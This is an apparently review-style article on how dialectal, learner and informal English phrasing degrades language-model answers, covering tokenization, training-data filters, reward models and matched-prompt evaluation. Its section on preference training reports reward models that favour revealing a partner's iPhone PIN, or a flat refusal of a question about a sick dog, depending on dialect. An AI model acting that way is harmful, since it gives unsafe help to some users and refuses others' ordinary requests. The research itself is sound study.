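# Non-Native and Dialectal Phrasing as a Distribution Shift in Deployed Language Models

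## Test phrasing, user phrasing and what counts as a shift

Companies build chatbots, writing aids and shopping assistants on large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmark questions are in standard English, the edited variety used in schools and publishing. Many users instead write in a learner's English, a regional or social dialect, or quick, unproofread messages. If the phrasing of a request (its wording, grammar, word order, idiom and spelling) makes a model answer it worse, the model's benchmark score overstates how well it serves those users.

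*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes two exchanges with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, on a product page for a jacket. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus named the fabric and gave the care instructions. When asked "this here jacket machine washable?", a version that a rule-based program had rewritten into African American English, Rufus replied with links to other jackets. One pair of exchanges cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that two people can ask for the same fact, which is on the page, and only one of them may get it.

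### Intent, speaker and text

Distribution shift is the general name for a mismatch between the inputs that developers used to train or test a model and the inputs it meets in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test. For phrasing, it helps to split the input into parts. Let z be the intent (what the person wants), s the speaker and x the text that arrives. A speaker s with intent z types x with probability P(x | z, s). Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, treat intent in a similar way, as a hidden variable behind many possible prompts. The overall chance of meeting a given prompt is then

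P(x) = Σ P(s) · P(z | s) · P(x | z, s),

with the sum running over all speakers and intents. P(s) is the mix of people, P(z | s) is what they ask for, and P(x | z, s) is how they put it. A benchmark draws almost entirely on one kind of speaker, the careful writer of standard English, while a public product draws on everybody. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes the same mismatch: evaluators write well-crafted, correctly spelled prompts, and users make errors because of limited proficiency, the conditions they type in, or simply their natural style.

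The correct answer y normally depends on z alone. Whether a jacket survives a washing machine does not depend on who is asking. The jacket case is therefore a covariate shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between input and correct output, p(y | x), stays the same.

Real prompts differ a great deal between groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models, and split them by date, type of user and region. They measured overlap with MAUVE, a score that is near 0 when two bodies of text have little in common. Prompts from different regions scored 0.05 on average, against 0.54 for prompts from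 different periods. They then fine-tuned small models on one group's prompts and tested them on a second group's prompts against models fine-tuned on that second group. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models trained on the first group lost 73 percent of the comparisons on average.

It is hard to say how much of that is due to phrasing. People in Tokyo and California ask about different things and also word their requests differently, so P(z | s) and P(x | z, s) change together in this data. A response can also lose a head-to-head comparison and still be correct. Isolating the effect of phrasing requires matched prompts, which make the same request in different words so that z stays fixed and only x varies.

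Sometimes the right answer depends on who is speaking. A British shopper who types "red jumper, age 8" wants a knitted top with sleeves, while an American probably wants a sleeveless dress to go over a shirt. To table a proposal means to start discussing it in a British meeting and to set it aside in an American one. In each case the same text expresses different intents, so p(y | x) itself changes from one group to the other, which is called concept shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and notes that a translation system might need a different output depending on location.

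A system can often repair this if it knows where the user is. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) explains that adding an indicator of the domain to the input can turn the problem, which it calls "label shift", back into a covariate shift. (Other writers use "label shift" for something else.) So a shop's assistant should use the speaker's country to interpret "jumper", but ignore the speaker's dialect once it has understood a question about washing. Phrasing can matter in other cases too. When someone asks for proofreading, the text itself is part of the request, and someone who writes beginner's English may well prefer a reply in simpler words, though the washing instructions should be the same.

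### Dialect, learner English and other variation

Unusual phrasing comes in several kinds, and one message can mix them. The dialect example in the table is the question Rufus failed, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Kind | The jacket question | What differs from standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | this here jacket machine washable? | "this here" for "this"; no "is" |
| Learner English | I can wash this jacket in machine? | Statement word order in a question; no article before "machine" |
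| Typing errors | is this jakcet machine washabel? | Letters out of place, grammar intact |
| Informality | can i chuck this in the wash or nah | Casual vocabulary, no capitals or punctuation |
| Code-switching | this jacket, ¿se puede lavar in the machine? | Two languages in one message |

A dialect has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, and its speakers follow rules just as speakers of the standard do. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognize African American English and take it into account in teaching standard English. In response to the public argument that followed, the Linguistic Society of America (1997) stated in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and that calling it "broken English" is incorrect. "This here", for example, is a regular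 feature in some dialects, according to the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database that professional linguists compile. Its entry on demonstratives with "here" and "there" in East Anglian English gives the example "This here book, them there books", and its entry for Colloquial American English lists the same construction.

Some of these rules carry meaning, most obviously in tense and aspect (how a verb places an action in time). In African American English, "she running" describes what she is doing now, and "she be running" describes what she does regularly. *Black English for Lawyers* compares an American lawyer who does not know the difference to one who practices in Britain without knowing what lifts and loos are. Stress on "been", which linguists write as BIN, also carries meaning. Yu and Farinella, in *Variability in the prosodic realization of remote past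 in African American English*, give the example "Lola BIN married", which means that Lola married long ago and is still married. Beyer, Edwards and Fuller (2015), in *Misinterpretation of African American English BIN by adult speakers*, found that speakers of standard American English could hear the difference between BIN and ordinary "been" but did not reliably infer the meaning. Ordinary spelling does not show the stress, so a model working from text has even less information than those listeners had.

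People have also made misreadings like this, with consequences. Harvey and colleagues cite the case of Warren Demesme, who asked for a "lawyer, dawg". An opinion at the Louisiana Supreme Court treated his request as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog".

Idioms also vary. A speaker of Indian English may close a message with "please do the needful", meaning "please do whatever is necessary". *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to dialects, gives the example of a customer's complaint in Northern British English: "Me parcel's not arrived; summat were up wi' the courier." The study assumes that a modern model will understand such a message but reply in standard American English. That may be true of general models, but the jacket exchange is a reason to check each product.

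Dialect is easy to mistake for carelessness because people often spell it as it sounds. "Talmbout" for "talking about" and "iont" for "I don't" look like typing errors, but they record a pronunciation. Speakers of any dialect can make typing errors by accident or choose to write informally, so a study that doesn't separate these from dialect can attribute their effects to dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with standard "translations" by crowdworkers. The workers had instructions to expand acronyms, fix punctuation, remove emoticons and keep swear words, but they often deleted the swear words too, so a model that reacts to profanity would appear to react to dialect on that data.

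Learner English differs from a dialect because its writers are usually aiming at standard English and have not fully acquired it. The distinction is not sharp, since many speakers of Indian English learned another language first, yet Indian English has stable rules of its own. Learners' departures from the standard are far from random. Features of a learner's first language (L1) carry over into the second, which linguists call L1 transfer. For example, "Why this jacket is so expensive?" keeps the word order of a statement, as questions do in many languages.

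Articles are a well-studied example. Chinese and Russian have no equivalents of "a" and "the". In *Definite and indefinite article accuracy in learner English*, Derkach and Alexopoulou (2023) compared 660 texts by learners with four first languages. Chinese and Russian speakers used articles less accurately than German and Brazilian Portuguese speakers, whose languages have them. Errors also depend on meaning. In earlier work that they review, Chinese speakers tended to accept "Computer is an electronic device", which refers to no particular computer, more than "Computer stands on the top of the office desk", which refers to a specific one. However, *Articles in child L2 English* concludes that children's article errors come mainly from the normal process of learning English and less from their first language.

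Proficiency is the other main influence. It is usually measured with the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which describes what a learner can do with the language at six levels, from A1 to C2. Researchers often merge these into A (basic), B (independent) and C (proficient). *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a system that rewrites benchmarks into other varieties of English. It uses a catalogue of 1,222 grammatical abilities sorted by CEFR level, and imitates level A writing by removing constructions that learners master only at B or C. It also varies the first language, since an Arabic speaker and an Italian speaker at the same level write differently.

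English written at a low proficiency level can be free of mistakes and still be hard to answer. For example, a writer who has not learned to build a conditional clause may leave the condition out. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) treats fluency as a composite of mechanical accuracy, vocabulary, organization and coherence, and a spell-checker improves only the first of these. Highly proficient writers can also use non-standard phrasing. Derkach and Alexopoulou note that even near-native writers have trouble with articles ("a" and "the").

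### Reliability

For a system that receives standard, non-native and dialectal phrasing, reliability has four parts: accuracy, consistency across phrasings, appropriate refusal, and performance for the group it serves worst.

A model can have the same accuracy, or share of right answers, on two phrasings and still be inconsistent. Suppose it gets 80 percent right in each phrasing but misses a different fifth of the questions each time. Then for 40 percent of the questions, getting a right answer depends on the wording. Under Kunievsky and Evans's strict definition, prompts with the same intent should produce the same distribution of responses, and prompts with different intents should produce different ones. The second condition rules out a model that gives one stock reply to everything. In a looser version, an evaluator may count "three" and "3" as the same answer. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge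 that consistent answers can still be false. A model with economic data only up to 2020 could describe the economy of 2023 wrongly in the same way however the question is phrased.

Refusals should be treated separately because refusing is sometimes the right reply. Harvey and colleagues contrast a customer service bot that won't answer a direct question, which is failing, with a tutoring bot that won't give away a solution, which is doing its job. The right policy depends on the product, but it should be applied equally to two people who make the same request.

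An average can hide poor accuracy for a small group of users. If 95 percent of users get correct answers 92 percent of the time and the remaining 5 percent get them 60 percent of the time, overall accuracy is still above 90 percent. The smaller group suffers a quality-of-service harm, meaning that the system works less well for them than for others.

### Four causes of a measured gap

Suppose a model scores ten points lower on dialect or learner prompts than on standard ones. At least four things could produce that gap, alone or together, and they need different remedies.

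The model may have misunderstood, meaning that it inferred the wrong intent from text that contained everything a competent reader of that variety needs. Rufus's reply looks like an example, since links to other jackets are what one would expect if the system took the question for a product search. This is a guess from the output, because nobody outside Amazon can see how the system produced it.

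A prompt may lack information the model needs. "I send back jacket" could come from a customer who has posted the jacket and is waiting for a refund, or from one who wants to know how to return it. Without a clear tense, no person or model can tell with confidence which is meant, and the best reply is to ask. Training the model on more learner English might teach it to ask, but could not supply the missing information.

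A model may also understand a request but answer differently because of what it infers about the speaker. Kunievsky and Evans point out that in the human writing that models train on, small differences in tone and word choice correlate with the writer's personality, mood and communication habits. A model can therefore learn to respond to a change in style even when the purpose is the same. This could lead to condescending answers, less detailed ones or unnecessary refusals, which a comprehension test would miss.

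The remaining possibility is that the test item is damaged. Researchers seldom have thousands of matched questions from real dialect speakers or learners, so they use programs to rewrite existing benchmarks, and a rewrite can change the question. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an arithmetic problem that began "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and the reader must partly guess the comparison on which the sum depends. They used a second model to filter out rewrites that altered the meaning, but when human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites it had accepted, about one in six still did. The answer key stays the same for those items, so a model can lose marks for reading the new question correctly. The jacket question also came from a rewriting program. Speakers of African American English had checked samples of that program's output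 for grammar, but a grammar check cannot establish whether many shoppers would type "this here jacket machine washable?"

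## How unfamiliar phrasing changes a model's output

Before a language model processes "this here jacket machine washable?", a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and gives each one a number. The model turns each number into a vector (a list of learned values), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Unusual phrasing can affect any of these steps. It can also matter earlier, when developers filter the text that a model learns from and then train the model to write replies that score well. The evidence for these effects is uneven. In some experiments, researchers changed one component and measured the result. In others, they found only a correlation, and some of the links are only plausible.

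### Tokenization

Most current models use byte-pair encoding to build their list of tokens. It starts from single bytes (roughly single letters in English), finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size. In English, "the" becomes a token within the first few merges. A rare spelling may never become one, so the tokenizer builds it from smaller tokens.

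Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) built a series of such tokenizers in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*. The table shows how one of them, with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces and the splitting rules of OpenAI's GPT-2, divides five words.

| Word | Kind | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| queer | Standard | queer |
| jumper | Standard in Britain | j + umper |
| y'all | Dialect | y + ' + all |
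| b4 | Informal spelling of "before" | b + 4 |
| teh | Typing error for "the" | te + h |

How a tokenizer splits a word depends mostly on how often the word appears in the sample of text used to build the tokenizer, and whether the word is spelled correctly has no effect. With a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, both "jumper" and the misspelling "teh" became single tokens.

To find out whether this affects answers, Wegmann and her co-authors trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, for each tokenizer. They used the same training text for every copy, so differences between the copies come from the tokenizer. They then tested the copies on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark whose tasks include judging whether two questions are duplicates. They used three versions of each task: the original, one with simulated typing errors, and one with simulated dialect.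 The scores are averages over the four tasks.

| Pieces in the list | Original | Typing errors | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |

Typing errors lowered performance by 6.9 points with the shortest token list and 14.0 with the longest. This is expected, since a tokenizer with only 500 pieces already splits most words into fragments, so a swapped letter changes little. The loss from dialect stays between 1.8 and 2.0 points at every size, probably because the dialect program mostly changes grammar and function words. "Where can I find me ethical hackers?" contains only ordinary words, which the tokenizer splits as usual. These results are causal evidence that tokenization matters for misspelled text, at least in small models, but they give little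 reason to blame it for trouble with dialect grammar. The simulated typing was also very bad ("Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?"), so the losses from real typing are probably smaller.

Results for larger models are similar. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared seven tokenizers, including GPT-5's, on tweets in African American English and human-written standard English versions of them. The tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard versions. Text that a program had converted from standard English into Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than the originals, perhaps because the conversion drops short words.

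Yang then gave nine models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, about 1,200 reasoning problems in standard and African American English. The models saw each problem once with normal tokens and once with every word cut into single characters. If bad splits explained why the models did worse on the dialect versions, cutting everything into characters should have closed the gap. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, which is about what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the splits a model meets at the moment of use are not the main cause. It doesn't clear the tokenizer entirely, because all nine models had learned from normally tokenized text and could have picked up the problem then. (Yang's introduction also claims that character tokens make the two versions more alike in how predictable they are, but the results show no consistent change.)

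### Competing readings

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Dropping "is" from "is this jacket machine washable?" lowers that product. The model has to continue from the text however improbable it is, so unusual wording does harm only when it changes the relative likelihood of the different things the writer could have meant.

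With z for the intent and x for the text, as before, Bayes' rule gives that balance for two readings:

P(z₁ | x) / P(z₂ | x) = [P(x | z₁) / P(x | z₂)] × [P(z₁) / P(z₂)]

The first factor on the right compares how often people with each intent would write exactly this text. The second compares how common the intents are. A language model has to approximate this calculation to predict what follows an ambiguous sentence, but it doesn't carry it out explicitly.

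Suppose a Spanish speaker types "Yesterday called the bank. What I should do?" The writer may mean that the bank called, because Spanish allows the subject to follow the verb ("ayer llamó el banco"). They may also mean "I called the bank" and have left out the pronoun, as Spanish allows and as English speakers do in notes. The right advice depends on which they meant. If someone claiming to be the bank called, that person may have been a fraudster, and the writer should ring the number printed on their card. A writer who made the call just needs help with whatever the bank told them.

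Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of people with this kind of problem received a call and 60 percent made one. Among writers of standard English, 1 in 10,000 of those who received a call would word it this way, compared with 20 in 10,000 of those who made one. The odds that the bank called are then 1/20 × 40/60 = 1/30, a probability of about 3 percent. Among Spanish-speaking learners, the two rates might be 30 and 20 in 10,000, which gives odds of 30/20 × 40/60 = 1, a probability of 50 percent. A model that had learned only how standard writers phrase things would confidently give the wrong advice to half of the learners who use this wording, when it should ask who called whom.

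The formula also separates rare wording from missing information. If a change of phrasing makes the text ten times rarer under both readings, the factor of ten cancels and the relative probability of the readings stays the same. This is roughly what happens with "this jacket machine washable?", which could hardly mean anything else. In the bank message, the word order and missing pronoun remove a cue, so even a perfect model of how Spanish speakers write English would give each reading a probability of 50 percent. A model can also give the wrong weight to a cue that is present, for instance by treating the habitual "be" in "she be running" as a mistake.

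There is plenty of evidence that dialect is harder for models to predict, but much less that this causes wrong answers. In nine base models (versions without chat training), Yang found that the average loss per token was 0.56 nats higher for African American English, so a typical token received a probability about 1.75 times lower. But predictability was a poor guide to accuracy. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in the standard problems made them harder to predict than the dialect versions, yet no noise or translation condition lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points, while dialect lowered it by 3.1. Length and predictability also diverged for Indian and Singaporean English, which took the fewest tokens of the rewritten dialects but were the hardest of them to predict.

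Rarity therefore can't explain all of the loss on dialect. Models may misread the grammar. The rewritten problems may also have lost information, though this is less likely because speakers of the dialect wrote them. Yang checked whether meaning survived by comparing embeddings (vectors that summarize a text), but only for two other collections of text. Two embeddings could also be very similar even if the rewrite lost one small word on which the answer depends.

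*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests how models respond when the preceding text is itself in dialect. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets in African American English into standard English, and split each tweet and translation into a context and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models favored "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole collection, all six gave standard continuations lower perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is), even after a dialect context. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a language model wrote the standard versions while people wrote the tweets, and models tend to predict machine-written text easily.

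The results were less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two continuations. After a dialect context, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9 percent of the time, whereas Google's Gemma-3 chose the dialect one 63.4 percent of the time. The Gemma-3 exception seems unreliable, because the same unmodified model chose dialect only 42.9 percent of the time on tweets set aside for a later experiment. The preference for standard wording was strongest in tweets with negative concord, where two negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". This is a correlation, and negative concord may not be the cause, because those tweets may also differ from the others in other ways.

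A model that continues a tweet in standard English may still have understood it. A second test, in which the six models labeled each text as positive, negative or neutral, comes closer to measuring understanding. To limit the influence of bad translation, the researchers looked at tweets that kept their label after being translated into standard English and back, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of these tweets still received a different label in standard English. The two models with the highest rates, Llama-3.1-70B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, also often changed their label between two dialect versions of the same tweet, so their labels seem to be unstable under any rewording.

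### Training data

When models predict dialect poorly, the likely cause is the text they were trained on. Developers collect most of this text from the web and discard a large part of it. Block lists remove any page that contains a listed word, usually a sexual or offensive one. Toxicity filters remove pages that resemble text human raters marked as offensive. Quality filters often keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and some use a small language model to discard text to which it assigns low probability. This last method could make the problem worse. A small model trained on standard English would assign low probability to dialect and discard it, and the next model, trained on the remaining text, would assign dialect an even lower probability.

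Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the block list for C4, a large collection of web pages, removed a disproportionate amount of African American English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the list. The list removed 37 percent of the 447,032 documents that a classifier labeled as African American English, compared with about 8 percent of all documents. They also used a separate program to detect grammatical features, and every feature it covered became less frequent after filtering. Omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering but not after.

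More recent text collections contain very little African American English. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open collections and found the dialect in 0.0009 to 0.18 percent of documents. The share was lowest in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, at about a thirtieth of the share in the general FineWeb collection. It was highest in RedPajama-v2, which applies relatively little filtering. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than standard English.

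These figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. It was trained on tweets, and when native speakers checked its choices in C4, they found features of the dialect in only 45 percent of the documents it gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. That share fell as the probability rose, to 23 percent at 0.9 and above. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names such as Lil Wayne. The comparison of 16 filters used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the classifier was least accurate, so some filters may have been correctly discarding junk pages.

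The same check showed that a simple count can also overstate how much writing by dialect speakers a collection contains. The native speakers judged that 51 percent of the documents in filtered C4 that did contain dialect features were probably not written by someone who grew up with the dialect. These included machine-generated pages and companies' marketing posts. At least 12 percent of the documents the classifier picked out of filtered C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on such text could learn to recognize the dialect's vocabulary but see few ordinary questions from people who speak it.

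The experiments with C4 show that a block list changes the mix of training text. The changed mix plausibly makes a model answer dialect prompts worse, but Deas and colleagues did not test this directly by training models with and without the removed documents. Companies keep the data behind their leading models private, so outsiders cannot check how they filter it.

A model trained on little dialect text might still handle dialect if it could carry over what it learns from standard text. Yang looked for signs of this in gradients, the adjustments that training on a given text would make to a model's parameters. A standard problem and its dialect version produced less similar gradients (a cosine similarity of 0.35) than two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Deleting 15 percent of the characters in standard text gave a similarity of 0.36, about the same as for dialect.

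Yang's conclusion that dialect is harder to learn from may be too strong. The adjustments come from predicting every word of the text, so they largely reflect surface form, and alternating capital and small letters lowered the similarity even further, to 0.29. All the problems also came from the same few benchmarks, whose shared style probably makes unrelated problems look alike. Yang trained no models and only measured finished ones, so the result fits the theory but doesn't establish it.

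### Preference training

After this first stage of training, developers usually adjust a model so that people like its replies. In the most common method, annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give a higher score to the reply they chose. Developers then train the original model to write replies that score well.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. They removed the programming items, leaving 1,843, and used two programs to rewrite the prompts and replies into African American English. One program changes grammar, and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. A reward model is right when it gives the better reply the higher score. All 17 were right less often on the rewritten items, by 4 percentage points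 on average and 7 at most, and the difference was statistically significant for 12.

Some of the errors concern safety. One reward model scored a refusal above a reply that gave out a number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another reward model erred toward refusal. For the same question about where to have a sick dog put down, it favored a sympathetic answer that suggested consulting a vet when the replies were in standard English, but a flat refusal when they were in dialect.

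How would such errors reach a user? In the usual mathematical description, training balances a high reward against staying close to the original model, and the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model back. For a given prompt, only differences between the rewards of possible replies matter. If a reward model took one point off every reply to a dialect prompt, the point would cancel out and the chatbot would answer as before. But suppose that a refusal scores 1 point more than a harmful reply when the prompt is in standard English, and 0.3 points less when it is in dialect. With β = 0.5 and a model that started out undecided, the trained chatbot would refuse the standard prompt about seven times as often as it gave the harmful reply. For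 the dialect prompt, it would give the harmful reply almost twice as often as it refused.

The drop in accuracy is therefore the most worrying result in Mire and colleagues, because it means the ranking of replies changed. They also found that when the prompt was in dialect, all 17 reward models scored standard English replies higher than dialect replies, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer in standard English. It is less clear whether this is bad for users. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

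Awkward rewriting may account for some of these effects. In an earlier evaluation of the spelling program on social media posts, speakers rated how well it kept the meaning at 4.69 out of 5, but rated its naturalness at only 3.01. When Mire and colleagues scored dialect and standard texts individually, rather than in pairs of better and worse replies, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to the standard version of the machine-rewritten material. On human-written pairs of dialect and standard texts, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt attached, unlike what reward models normally score, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that clumsy phrasing partly explains the lower scores for machine-rewritten dialect.

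Yang's results for ten reward models are also mixed. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in dialect. Overall, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and higher for dialect on logic and planning problems, but all the differences were small. As argued above, such a gap would not by itself change which answer the training favors, because the answer was the same in both cases. The results are therefore evidence against a general penalty for dialect, but they do not rule out the ranking errors that Mire and colleagues found.

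Both studies changed the wording and found that reward models' scores changed as a result. Neither trained a chatbot on those scores, so it is reasonable to infer that the scoring errors also affect what users read, but this still needs to be tested.

### Inside the network

Several researchers have looked for dialect in a model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. A simple method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from these vectors. Yang's probe used the hidden state just before the model answered, and distinguished problems in standard English from those in African American English with at least 99 percent accuracy in all nine models. When the text was split into characters, accuracy was still at least 86 percent. So information about the user's phrasing is still present when the answer begins, and a model could use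 it to respond to who seems to be asking. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Yang also compared the hidden states for standard and dialect versions of a text layer by layer. They started out different, became similar in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output. Translations and text with scrambled characters followed the same curve, so it is weak evidence that dialect in particular makes the model lose meaning it had already extracted. Similarity at the final layer didn't predict accuracy. On the reasoning problems, the dialect versions stayed closest to the standard ones and still produced the most errors.

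Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden states and observing the output. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, researchers added random noise to the vectors of dialect features in a tweet, then restored the original hidden state in one layer at a time to find the four layers where this most favored the dialect continuation. At those layers they then added a "dialect direction", the average difference between the hidden states for dialect tweets and for their standard translations. With this direction added, the models chose the dialect continuation after a dialect context 18 to 24 percentage points more often. They also gave the two versions of a tweet the same sentiment label 4 to 14 points more often.

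This is causal evidence that the chosen layers influence both behaviors, but it doesn't show that a model's misunderstanding of dialect occurs in those layers. Two versions of a tweet can receive the same wrong label, and the researchers did not measure whether the change helped the models answer factual questions in dialect. They checked for side effects with two standard benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of arithmetic, and scores changed by at most 2.5 points.

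Information about dialect seems to be spread widely through the network. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) searched models of Arabic for individual neurons that respond to a particular dialect. Less than 1 percent of the units they examined did so, and these accounted for only 5 to 21 percent of the dialect direction. Amplifying these neurons strengthened some dialects when the prompt was already in dialect, but did not produce dialect from a prompt in standard Arabic. Adding the whole direction to the model's activations worked in both cases. If English is similar, developers will not be able to remove a model's sensitivity to dialect by switching off a few neurons. However, these experiments measured which dialect the models wrote in, not how well they answered.

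## Building and scoring matched prompts

To measure the effect of phrasing alone, a researcher words the same request in two ways, sends both versions to the same model and compares the answers. Everything else must stay the same, including the model's settings, the documents it can consult and the answer key. Each version also needs a fresh conversation, because otherwise the first exchange could affect the second answer. When Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, they opened a new Amazon account and cleared the chat history after every question.

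Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Both versions of a prompt ask the same question, so the question's difficulty largely cancels out when their scores are compared. If the dialect and standard prompts covered different questions, part of any gap would come from one set being harder.

Producing the second version of each prompt takes most of the work. It can come from speakers' own prompts, human rewriting, a program that applies grammatical rules, or a language model.

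### Prompts that people write

Harvey and colleagues call prompts from speakers themselves the gold standard. Such prompts have the right vocabulary and spelling, and they contain each dialect feature as often as people really use it, which may be less often than a test designer expects. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 five-turn stretches of conversation from recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect. They used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, because people often shift toward standard English with strangers. A linguist looked for five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the omission of "is", and found none of them in 37 of the 100 stretches. The dialect has many more than five features, but a test set with several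 in every sentence would still be unrealistic. People may also use fewer of them when typing to a chatbot than when talking to a friend.

Prompts that speakers write themselves are expensive to collect and have no matching version in the standard variety. One solution is to describe a situation to speakers of both varieties ("you want to know whether this jacket can go in the washing machine") and let each ask in their own words. They may include different details, so someone still has to check that the requests match.

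In human rewriting, a dialect speaker rewrites an existing benchmark question in their dialect. The original answer key still applies, and the speaker can change vocabulary and sentence structure as well as grammar. The result can still be unnatural. A rewriter who sees the standard sentence may keep more of its wording than they normally would, or may overuse dialect features because they were asked to write in dialect.

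Rewriting in the other direction has similar problems. In the dataset of "translated" tweets described earlier, over 10 percent of the translations contained fewer swear words than the originals. The crowdworkers also made the language more formal, expanding contractions and turning a tweet that told someone to "swerve" into a request to stop. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the dialect tweets with ordinary tweets by other people instead, which would make the formality more similar but mean the texts were no longer pairs.

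### Rewriting by rule

Most rule-based rewriting of English relies on eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties. It covers 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties, including some pidgins and creoles. The features fall into 12 areas of grammar, such as pronouns, negation and word order. For each variety, an expert rated how common each feature is.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, turned 189 of these features into rules that a program can apply to standard English text, and combined them into 50 dialects. The program first parses a sentence, labeling each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words. Each rule then looks for the structure it can change. One rule produces the "give" passive of Colloquial Singapore English. Take the sentence "The boy was scolded by his teacher":

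1. The program finds a passive verb ("was scolded") that has both a subject ("the boy") and an agent ("his teacher").
2. It keeps the subject and puts "give" after it.
3. It adds the agent, without "by".
4. It adds the main verb in its base form.

The result is "The boy give his teacher scold." The rule does not change "The boy was scolded," because that sentence has no agent. To produce a dialect, the program goes through all of the dialect's rules this way, and whether it applies each one depends partly on chance.

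| eWAVE rating | Meaning | Chance of applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| B | Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| C | Exists, but extremely rare | 30% |
| D | Known to be absent | 0% |

These percentages have a weak basis. In the atlas's *Introduction*, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret use the weights 1, 0.6 and 0.3 to summarize how pervasive a feature is across varieties. They call this choice "certainly only one of many" and add that their experts did not all draw the line between ratings in the same place. Used as probabilities, the weights make rare features far too common. If a sentence has room for five features that experts call extremely rare, the program will use at least one of them 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

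Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 speakers through Amazon's crowdwork site to check the output, after a short quiz on which sentences sounded grammatical to them. The annotators compared about 19,000 standard sentences with their converted versions and marked any change that was ungrammatical in their own dialect. For the 92 rules with enough examples to score, a majority of annotators accepted the result at least 81 percent of the time, and 55 rules had no rejections. But coverage was very uneven. Twenty-nine annotators spoke Chicano English, and only one spoke urban African American English, the dialect of the jacket question that Rufus failed.

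Whole sentences fared worse than single rules because errors accumulate. If each rule is right 95 percent of the time and eight rules apply, the whole sentence is right only 66 percent of the time. In tests by Ziems and colleagues, speakers of Indian English, which has many dialect features, accepted 66.1 percent of the converted questions from CoQA, a reading comprehension benchmark. Speakers of Chicano English accepted 82.7 percent.

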